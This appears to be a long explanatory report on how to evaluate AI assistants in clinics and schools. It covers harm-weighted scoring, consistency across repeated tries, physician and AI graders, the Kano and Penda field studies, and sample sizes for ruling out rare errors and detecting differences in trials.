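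Errors count 1, 8 or 24 depending on whether the possible harm is mild, moderate or severe. Suppose a case calls for eight actions. Omitting one could cause severe harm, omitting either of two others could cause moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining five could cause mild harm. Their total weight is 24 + 16 + 5 = 45. An assistant that recommends everything except the action that prevents severe harm has covered seven of the eight actions, or 88%, but only 21 of the 45 points of weight, or 47%. If it also recommends one mildly harmful action, 21 of the 22 points of weight in its advice are appropriate, or 95%. Wu and colleagues combine the two weighted percentages into an F1 score, which is 0.63 here and would be 0.88 without the weights.

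Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, depending on the system. More than 80% of those errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. An assistant that refuses every difficult question would look safe in a test that counted only bad advice.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission and harm from bad advice separately, with higher numbers meaning more harm. GPT-5.2 did far better than Mistral Large on bad advice, at 0.09 against 0.61, but worse on omission, at 1.13 against 0.86. Which of the two is safer depends on who is asking. A specialist will probably notice a missing step and may be more at risk from a wrong step stated confidently, while a community health worker may notice neither.

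The NOHARM percentages should be read cautiously because the automated grader was strict. It often counted an action as omitted when a reply implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned advice to patients or follow-up visits that a doctor might have arranged anyway. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values. That is a good reason to use them for comparing models, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so a clinic should look at the rate of severe errors as well as the combined score.

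### Getting it right every time

A benchmark usually reports how a model does on average. Somebody who relies on it for the same kind of decision every day also needs to know how often it gets through a run of decisions without a mistake. If a system is right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it is right k times in a row is pᵏ. At 97%, ten in a row has a probability of

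0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so there is about a one-in-four chance of at least one error. Researchers call this measure "pass^k", and any single failure in k tries counts as a failure. It is easily confused with "pass@k", which counts a success if any of the k tries works. A model that is right half the time scores 94% on pass@4 and 6% on pass^4. The first figure suits a mathematician who needs one valid proof and can discard the failures. A patient usually gets one answer and cannot tell which kind it is.

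The same arithmetic applies to jobs with several steps. In PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, models carry out clinical tasks in an electronic record, and they pass a case only if they pass every checkpoint. The ten leading models failed 912 of roughly 6,700 checkpoints, or 14%. Cases average 6.7 checkpoints each, so if failures were independent, models failing at that rate would get fewer than four cases in ten entirely right.

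*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and tested 18 models on them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and could solve every family when given four tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The gap between what a model could do and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

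Seventy-three per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. This matters if a school lets pupils submit photographs of their working or a health worker sends in a picture of a rash.

These figures don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. Reliability testing samples the cases that users will bring, so it may uncover fewer new faults but gives better evidence about what a user can expect. Kelly and colleagues' exam is closer to testing to discover faults.

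The results also show why pᵏ is only a starting point. If a family counts as passed when all four questions are right on all four tries, a model needs 16 correct answers. With a 97% chance of getting each answer right and independent errors, it would pass 61% of families. The best models averaged 86%, so they must have made repeated errors in a few families and none in most.

Medical cases behave in the same way. Wu and colleagues presented each case in ten further versions, with changes that specialists had agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on these versions. Results for versions of the same case were also strongly related, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.85. To see what that means, take a system that is right 97% of the time, and suppose that its errors on two versions of a case have a correlation of 0.7. Once it has got the first version wrong, the chance that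 it also gets the second wrong is

0.03 + 0.7 × 0.97 ≈ 0.71

If errors were independent, the figure would be 0.03. A clinician who doubts an answer and asks the same model again in slightly different words will therefore usually get the same mistake back, and may take it as confirmation. A different model gives a better second opinion. When Wu and colleagues had models review answers, review by another company's model worked better than self-review by 2.6 percentage points overall, which suggests that models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

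Errors are easier to find and avoid when they cluster in one kind of case. If an assistant always mishandles drug doses for newborns, a clinic can stop using it for newborns. The clinic would have no such group to exclude if the errors occurred at random.

### Placing tasks by difficulty

To predict which cases will go wrong, testers need to know what makes a case hard. Exam designers have long used item response theory, which puts the people taking a test and its questions on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a system of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b is

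P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the task separates strong candidates from weak ones. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. With a set to 1, a task two units below the system's ability gives it an 88% chance, and a task two units above gives it 12%.

The numbers in the formula are calculated from which test-takers passed which questions, so they shift when testers add new models. A teacher also can't tell from a difficulty of 1.3 why a question is hard. And a single scale suits people better than models, because models can solve a difficult problem and then fail at a simple one.

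Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin by describing what a task demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand and had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on each, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, lists most of the scales, including quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, knowing what one does not know, and modelling other minds. A well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

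Testing a model on the rated questions gives it a level on every scale, and anyone can compare these levels with the demands of a new task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, however strong its third is. For new kinds of tasks, their predictions were better than those from methods that learn patterns in the text of questions without rating the questions' demands.

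This is a promising way to describe teaching. The fractions hint needs very little mathematics. The tutor mostly has to work out what the girl was thinking when she added the tops and the bottoms, so a school that chose its tutor by maths scores would be using the wrong scale. In the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model, while models that reason at length did better at modelling minds. A small model that reasons well might follow a pupil's thinking but not know enough pharmacology to advise a nurse.

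The method needs more work. Those 15 models are now old. The questions came from ordinary benchmarks, so the profiles do not cover how a system handles a long conversation with a frustrated teenager. Zhou and colleagues leave interactive tests for later.

### The user is part of the result

All these methods can test a model without a user. Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model as used by particular people under particular conditions, and an experiment in the NOHARM study supports this. The researchers recruited 101 American doctors, mostly from general and emergency medicine, and gave each of them six of the cases. Every doctor wrote two treatment plans with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

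Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, and the improvement was larger among those who actually used it, though those doctors may have differed in other ways. But doctors with AI still scored lower than leading models working alone. The chat records cover only 72 of the 101 doctors, who exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case. These doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice, because the doctors also knew things the model had missed.

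Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the benchmark rewards complete plans and busy doctors write short ones. The doctors may also have had good reasons to reject some of the advice.

The gap could be even wider for members of the public. A doctor usually selects the relevant facts before asking a question, while a worried parent may leave out an important one. HealthBench includes conversations with missing details to test whether the model asks for them. But the conversation ends there, so the test cannot show whether the parent would have understood the question or answered it correctly. *InclusionMed* reviewed 388 candidate benchmarks, and none of those in its final collection were designed mainly for patients and the public.

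OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the company's own product. A panel of physicians preferred replies from GPT-5.5 Instant to replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. This is good evidence about the quality of the text, but weaker evidence about how well patients could use it, because the panel only read the replies and a physician is better placed than most patients to act on them.

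### A capability statement

A school or clinic can combine these measurements into a short statement of what a product can do, for whom and under what conditions. The example below covers GPT-6 Astra as a reference tool for clinicians, using the results from *InclusionMed*.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Write the next reply to a clinician's professional question |
| Users | Clinicians who can judge the reply; no evidence here for patients, or for community health workers |
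| Language and place | No separate scores by language. Across the project's five benchmarks, 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable location were set in the United States |
| Conditions | 525 written cases, one reply to each, no access to the patient, automated grading against physicians' criteria |
| Typical result | 67.7 out of 100 on assessment and diagnosis, 63.3 on treatment planning |
| Worst result | 56.3 on medical calculation, the lowest type of expertise. Each case had eight runs, but the scores are averages and do not give the worst of the eight |
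| Known failures | Weaker in paediatrics (56.5) than in obstetrics and gynaecology (74.0); completed only 16% of runs on American healthcare administration tasks |

GPT-6 Astra had some of the best scores in the project, but the statement gives a clinic in rural Kenya little reason to rely on the model. The users, the place and probably the language are different. The worst result is also an average over a category, while the clinic needs to know about the worst reply to a single patient. The clinic could fill some of these gaps by testing the model on its own cases. It might put 100 past consultations to the model five times each, in the words its staff use, and ask experienced clinicians to record how many cases the model got right all five times and how much harm the worst reply could have done.

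For an AI tutor, the description of the users should give the pupils' age and reading level, and the typical result should include how they did afterwards without help. Any statement of the ability needs a date and the exact model version, because an update can make every number in it wrong.

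## Who can tell whether the AI's advice was right?

Asking experienced clinicians to mark an AI's replies assumes they can recognise a right answer. In an exam they can, because whoever wrote the case decided what was wrong with the patient. But Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that in real clinics a patient's true condition is generally unknown. For example, a man with a headache may take some tablets home without anyone learning whether he had malaria.

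The same team checked one AI medical assistant in several ways at once in a study in Kano, Nigeria. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that the assistant looked useful or nearly useless depending on who checked it.

### The Kano study

The study ran from January to May 2025 in two private outpatient clinics. The 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are sometimes the main provider in a rural Nigerian clinic. Each patient went through the same steps:

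1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan, including any tests and what to prescribe if they came back positive.
2. The AI commented on the written note, and the worker revised the plan or left it alone.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided all the actual care.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them.
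5. The physician read the results and then rated the worker's two plans, labelled A and B at random, without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

Every patient had both an assisted and an unassisted plan, so sicker patients in one group could not skew the comparison. Three academic physicians from Kano also reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients.

Because of a software error, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first until late February. They tended to judge the first plan more harshly, so Abaluck and colleagues used the physicians' ratings only from the 491 later visits. For comparisons that did not depend on those ratings, they used all 660 visits.

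### Four different verdicts

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, yet 10 of 18 said in an exit survey that its feedback had contained errors. They had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which may have discouraged them.

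The physicians who had examined the patients were much less impressed. They found something wrong with 64% of the unassisted plans, and the AI lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, which rules out a large improvement on this measure. Assisted plans omitted needed medicines slightly less often and included useless tests slightly more often. There was weak evidence that the AI removed some of the most harmful plans, about one for every hundred patients, which would be a valuable benefit if a larger study confirmed it.

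The academic physicians, who read the notes but never met the patients, clearly preferred the assisted plans. The 59 cases they reviewed were not typical, because the researchers picked ones where the on-site physician had seen serious harm or a big difference between the two plans. But the on-site physicians had rated the same 59 cases, so the two groups' ratings can be compared directly.

| Ratings of the same 59 patients | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
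|---|---|---|
| Unassisted plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with AI | −16 points | −4 points |
| Unassisted plans that risked long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change with AI | −8 points | −7 points |
| How much more often the assisted plan was the less harmful one | +25 points | −7 points |

None of the on-site physicians' changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The two groups' estimates are closest for long-term harm, where they are about the same size, but the on-site estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

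The laboratory tests gave a third kind of answer. The next table counts the tests that each plan would have ordered.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Cases tested: unassisted / assisted / physician | Tests on patients without it: unassisted / assisted / physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 13 / 12 / 9 | 300 / 278 / 129 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 of 354 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 25 / 38 / 11 |
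| Anaemia | 49 of 449 | 4 / 5 / 4 | 37 / 60 / 16 |

The AI prevented some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. Across all three, the assisted plans would have led to testing in 20 of the 79 cases, compared with 19 for the unassisted plans. The AI made no significant difference to whether patients would have received the right treatment for these conditions.

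The one malaria case that dropped out shows how a worker can misapply good advice. The AI had told the worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

Treating the physicians' judgments as the truth is risky, because the physicians ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, no more than the health workers did without AI.

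### A more consistent note about the wrong illness

Suppose a woman tells a health worker that she is tired and has a headache. The worker suspects malaria and does not ask about her periods, which have been heavy for months. The AI points out that the plan has no malaria test, no dose and no advice about when to come back, and the worker adds all three. The note is now more complete and consistent, so a physician who reads it later will probably give it a higher mark. But the woman is still anaemic and nobody has looked for it. Neither the AI nor the physician could know about a symptom that the worker never wrote down.

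Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this explanation by running the AI again on the worker's plan combined with the physician's description of the patient's symptoms. Its suggestions about tests moved closer to what the physician had ordered. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's, so poor notes were only part of the problem.

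They cannot be the whole reason the two groups of physicians disagreed, because the academics also had the on-site physician's notes and the test results. A manual review traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted workers to act on this, and the academics gave more credit for that than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term danger, but the on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Researchers would have had to follow the patients for years to settle this.

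Workers were only slightly more likely to follow the AI's helpful suggestions than its unhelpful ones, even though they had been trained to adopt only advice they agreed with. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. Workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. These figures rely on GPT-5 to sort the suggestions and judge whether workers followed them, and they treat the physician's plan as correct.

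The study has several limits. The health workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so they faced no patient demanding antibiotics and had no income at stake. The clinics were private, their workers were better trained than average, and the study took place outside the malaria season. In 77% of visits the worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician, so many cases were harder than this kind of worker usually handles alone. The blinding was imperfect, since physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

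*Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and today's models might well give better advice. Even a better model would need an independent check, because a reviewer who has only the notes cannot see what the worker missed.

### When physicians disagree about the same record

Even physicians who read the same notes often disagree about them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier Penda Health study in Nairobi, in which 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their scores were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the part of the visit.

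That sounds respectable until chance is taken into account. Researchers do this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The Penda raters' kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error. If two physicians each find a diagnostic error in a third of visits, they would agree on 56% of visits by chance, and a kappa of 0.23 would mean they agree on about 66%. The raters had training calls, worked examples and regular office hours for questions, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

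In Kano, the kappas between on-site and academic physicians were below 0.06 for short-term harm and around 0.3 for long-term harm.

A large study can still be useful when raters disagree in this way. If one rater is strict and another lenient, and both see assisted and unassisted visits equally often, their differences mostly cancel out over thousands of records. But a single physician's opinion is a poor guide to whether the AI was right about one patient. And a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for thorough notes, remains no matter how many records they read.

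### AI systems as graders

Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the records, using the same instructions they gave their physicians. HealthBench also uses a language model as a grader, but for replies. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had the AI.

| Type of error | Graded by physicians | Graded by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% lower | 46% lower |
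| Choice of tests | 10% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 16% lower | 19% lower |
| Treatment | 13% lower | 22% lower |

GPT-4.1 also agreed with physicians more often than they agreed with one another. On history-taking, its score was within one point of a physician's 87% of the time, while two physicians' scores were that close 78% of the time. This does not establish that GPT-4.1 was the better grader or that the larger benefit was the true one.

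Korom and colleagues themselves raise a less flattering explanation. Penda's assistant ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and clinicians edited their notes in response to its warnings. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. If clinicians revise their notes in response to one model's warnings, a similar model will probably rate those notes highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A grader can agree well with physicians on most records and still be biased towards one group.

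Newer AI graders appear useful for some tasks and unreliable for others. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with physicians as graders on five sets of clinical cases. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other, while GPT-5 agreed with them 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was the harshest of the three leading models on one set and the most lenient on another, so no fixed correction would have made its scores accurate on both sets.

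To remedy this, Buckley and colleagues trained a much smaller model on physicians' scores from only 2 to 46 cases per task. On three of the five sets, it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. But a grader trained this way learns to copy a particular panel, including the panel's mistakes. The team also found that GPT-5 could earn high marks after seeing only the first sentence or two of a case, and suggested that the physicians' marking schemes may reward good guesses.

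Graders have particular trouble with missing information. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could tell when an answer to a patient's question left out something important. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the models would have picked out the incomplete one 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason in only 24.6% of cases. In an example about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, and the model wanted one about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, but the weakness matters because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

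A reference answer makes grading easier. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a model that could compare each reply with the official answer agreed with medical experts at a kappa of 0.65. But a clinic has no official answer for most of its patients. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI grader against physicians on each criterion separately, since a grader that spots factual gaps well may still judge safety badly. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a grader from the same family as the model it grades may miss the same errors. Buckley and colleagues found no general tendency for models to favour their own answers, so this risk needs checking case by case.

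Even a perfect grader of written plans would not solve the Kano problem. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians also wrote a plan, saw an AI's advice and could then revise the plan. The patients were written scenarios, and an automated grader scored the plans. This is a quick way to compare models, but written scenarios can't reproduce cases where a physician forgets to ask about a symptom.

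### Sources of truth, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the available checks roughly by how much they can reveal, with the equivalent for an AI tutor.

| In a clinic | In a school | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health worker says the advice helped | The pupil says the session helped | Almost nothing | Errors the user cannot recognise |
| An AI grader reads the notes | An AI grader reads the chat | Very low | Facts missing from the record, and faults it shares with the assistant |
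| A physician reads the notes | A teacher reads the chat | Minutes of expert time | Facts missing from the record |
| A physician examines the patient independently | A teacher questions the pupil in person | A second consultation or a short interview | The expert's own mistakes |
| Everyone with relevant symptoms has a laboratory test | Everyone takes a later test without the tutor | Low per test, but many people must take it | Illnesses or skills that the test does not cover |
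| A randomised trial compares patients' health afterwards | A randomised trial compares exam results months later | High, often with thousands of people | Which piece of advice made the difference |

Stronger evidence can cost less. A urine test in Kano cost about 50 cents, far less than an hour of a physician's time, but it could not show whether a worker had handled a patient's blood pressure well.

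Patient outcomes can also mislead if researchers measure the wrong ones. For example, patients who seek care elsewhere after a visit may not have had poor care. Korom and colleagues found that patients whose medicines a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients were probably pleased to get an antibiotic they did not need.

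A clinic can check every consultation with an inexpensive method and a sample of them with a more reliable one. Suppose an AI grader reads 1,000 consultations and flags 100 as wrong. A physician then examines the patients from 50 flagged and 50 unflagged consultations, chosen at random, and finds errors in 40 of the flagged consultations and 5 of the unflagged ones. That suggests about 80 errors among the 100 flagged consultations and 90 among the other 900, so the grader missed more than half. The estimate of 90 is imprecise, and the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 190. But a clinic that rechecked only the flagged cases would have had no evidence of those errors. The physician has to examine the patients within a day or so, before the illness changes.

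### The check that schools can use

Graders of AI tutors have similar weaknesses. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model and experienced human tutors ranked replies to maths students. The model's rankings correlated with the tutors' at 0.79 for how caring the replies were, but only 0.54 for how useful they were. A school that relied on such a grader would get a better measure of how caring a tutor is than of how useful it is.

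In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared two AI tutors in a programming course at Berkeley. Both used GPT-4, but the second also looked for likely misconceptions before replying. An AI grader scored them almost equally on giving guidance, at 89% and 90%, and marked the second slightly lower on making the next step clear. Yet students acted on a larger share of the second tutor's feedback in all five assignments. On the first assignment, students correctly applied 56% of the feedback they acted on from the second tutor, compared with 26% from the first. The tutors served different year groups, which may explain some of the gap. Correcting a program with help also does not prove that a student could write the next one alone.

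Teachers' judgements are not enough to show whether an AI's advice was right. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers of English mostly approved of an AI's comments on essays, and students gave the comments more likes than dislikes, but the two groups did not tend to favour the same ones.

Schools have a great advantage over clinics because they can test what a pupil knows. Pupils should take the test without the AI tutor and some time after the lessons. Some questions should be new, because a pupil may remember that 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6 and still be unable to add 1/4 and 2/5.

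Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of AI tutors and found that 87.5% assessed the quality of the teaching, while 38.6% measured any later result for the learner or the task. Evidence that learning lasted or carried over to new problems was even rarer. Much of the research therefore relies on the weaker checks in the table.

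## How many cases does it take to rule out rare, serious errors?

A clinic that can judge an assistant's advice correctly still has to decide how much of it to check. By checking 100 consultations, it can learn whether the assistant often forgets to ask about allergies. But it would very likely miss a mistake that kills one patient in 5,000, because about 98% of samples that size would contain no example of it.

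### The rule of three

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

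p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 100 cases with no serious error, the rule gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. They urge surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

The table shows how many error-free cases it takes to rule out each error rate. It assumes a clinic company with 1,000 visits a day and a physician who needs ten minutes to judge each case.

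| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Days to collect them | Physician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than 1 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 50,000 hours |

The cases in the last row would take one physician about 25 years of full-time work. All the rows assume that the test finds no failures. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would need nearly 60% more cases to make the same claim.

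### Penda's audit of 100 cases

Penda Health carried out an audit of this kind soon after it introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. According to Korom and colleagues, the company's quality team scored the AI's output in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to analyse. In the other 99 cases, 64 outputs scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found no harmful output.

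This was a sensible early check, and it gave Penda the confidence to keep developing the tool. But the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful output at 3%. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so if clinicians used the AI in all of them, it could have produced harmful output in 30 visits a day without contradicting the audit.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, later found harmful advice in 7.8% of 1,469 consultations at the same company. At that rate, the chance of 99 clean cases is

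(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. Even if the cases were so alike that 99 of them carried only as much information as 50, the chance would be about 2%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the two checks probably measured different things.

The definition of harm is one likely difference. Penda's team gave each output a single score, so a long and mostly helpful answer could have earned a 4 despite one bad recommendation. The later reviewers judged whether an answer contained any harmful recommendation, and they counted omitting a critical possible diagnosis as harm. They classed 37 of the 115 harmful answers as major concerns, and those 37 made up 2.5% of consultations. If Penda's team would have failed only those, its audit had about an 8% chance of coming out clean, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

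In the audit, Penda's staff judged their own company's tool. For the later review, Penda recruited 30 Kenyan doctors through an open advertisement, and the research team trained them. The doctors' verdicts are also open to question. One doctor contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later check found that many of the 37 were judgement calls, mostly about answers that agreed with a mistake already in the clinician's notes.

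The software version explains less of the difference between the two checks, because both covered the first version, which clinicians consulted by pressing a button. However, the later review looked only at the most comprehensive type of response, which was several paragraphs long and so had more room for a bad recommendation. Neither check provides much evidence about the second version, which runs automatically and which Penda's clinics used in the randomised trial.

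### When a few errors do turn up

In the Eedi trial, reviewers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by the AI tutor, or about one in 720 (0.14%). With so few errors, chance could easily have produced two or ten instead, and the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.04% to 0.32%. A school network whose pupils received 10,000 such messages a day would expect 4 to 32 factual errors daily, if its pupils and topics resembled those in the trial and nobody checked the drafts.

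The true uncertainty is greater than that, because messages in the same conversation are related. A model that misunderstands a pupil's question may repeat the mistake in its next three messages. The count also gives every factual error the same weight. It gives a good idea of how often the tutor gets a highest common factor wrong, but it doesn't show how the tutor replies to a pupil who mentions self-harm, unless enough pupils mentioned it during the trial.

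### Detecting a difference between two groups

An audit estimates how often the AI errs. To find out whether patients do better or worse with it, researchers have to compare two groups, and that usually takes many more people. If a fraction p₁ of patients have a bad outcome without the AI and p₂ with it, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

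The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose 2.0% of patients have a treatment failure without the AI, and the AI cuts this to 1.8%. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 73,000

so the trial needs about 146,000 patients altogether. The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

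Agweyu and colleagues planned the Kenyan trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, for which the formula gives only about 2,300 patients per group. Halving them would be remarkable, since many failures have little to do with what the clinician wrote down. The trial was therefore too small to detect the modest benefit that seems more plausible.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, but NPR's article does not give the size of that difference. If he meant treatment failures, 139,000 patients in total would be enough to detect a fall of about a tenth, as in the example above. He may instead have meant a rarer outcome. The trial report mentions simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events required more than 100,000 patients, and NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's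 *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) links that figure to hospitalisation and death. Only 17 of the 4,654 patients in the group without AI were hospitalised or died. For an outcome that rare, 139,000 patients would be enough to detect a fall of a little under a quarter. Neither calculation allows for clustering, so a real trial would need more people or would detect only larger effects.

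Tutoring trials can be much smaller. For test scores, the number of pupils per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.25 SD needs about 250 pupils per group, roughly a three-hundredth of the number of patients in the example above. Every pupil's score contributes information about the size of the effect, while 98 patients in 100 simply have no treatment failure.

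A trial with 250 pupils is too small to show a school that a tutor is safe. Even if none of them received a dangerous reply, such replies could still reach more than one pupil in 100, by the rule of three.

### People who share a clinician or a class

These formulas assume independent results, which patients of the same clinical officer or pupils in the same class do not provide. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

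design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of people in each cluster, and r, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. If r is 0, clustering makes no difference. If r is 1, everyone in a cluster has the same result, so a class of 25 provides no more information than one pupil.

The Kenyan trial's plan assumed about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an r of only 0.0056. Even that small correlation makes 9,000 patients statistically equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones. Clusters in schools are usually smaller, but the correlation within them may be much stronger. With classes of 25 and an r of 0.15, the design effect is 4.6, and the tutoring trial needs about 1,150 pupils per group instead of 250.

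Clustering also limits what a small organisation can learn by running a trial for longer. As each officer sees more patients, the design effect grows almost as fast as the number of patients. With 103 officers and an r of 0.0056, the trial could never give more information than about 18,000 independent patients would, even if it ran for decades. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% with 90 patients per officer, it would need about 2,400 officers. A company with around 100 officers cannot detect a fall that small alone, so several clinic networks or a national health service would have to take part.

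### Why "no significant difference" is not proof of safety

The Kenyan trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. A trial with ten patients in each group would probably have found none either, even if the AI had tripled the failure rate. A trial can find no significant difference because the two groups fared equally well or because it was too small to detect a difference.

The confidence interval helps to distinguish the two. In the Kenyan trial, the adjusted odds ratio for hospitalisation or death was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The data are compatible with anything from a 70% cut in the odds to nearly double the odds, which would mean about three more hospitalisations or deaths per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that care with and without the AI is equally safe. But they also call the assistance "safe" in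 their abstract, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

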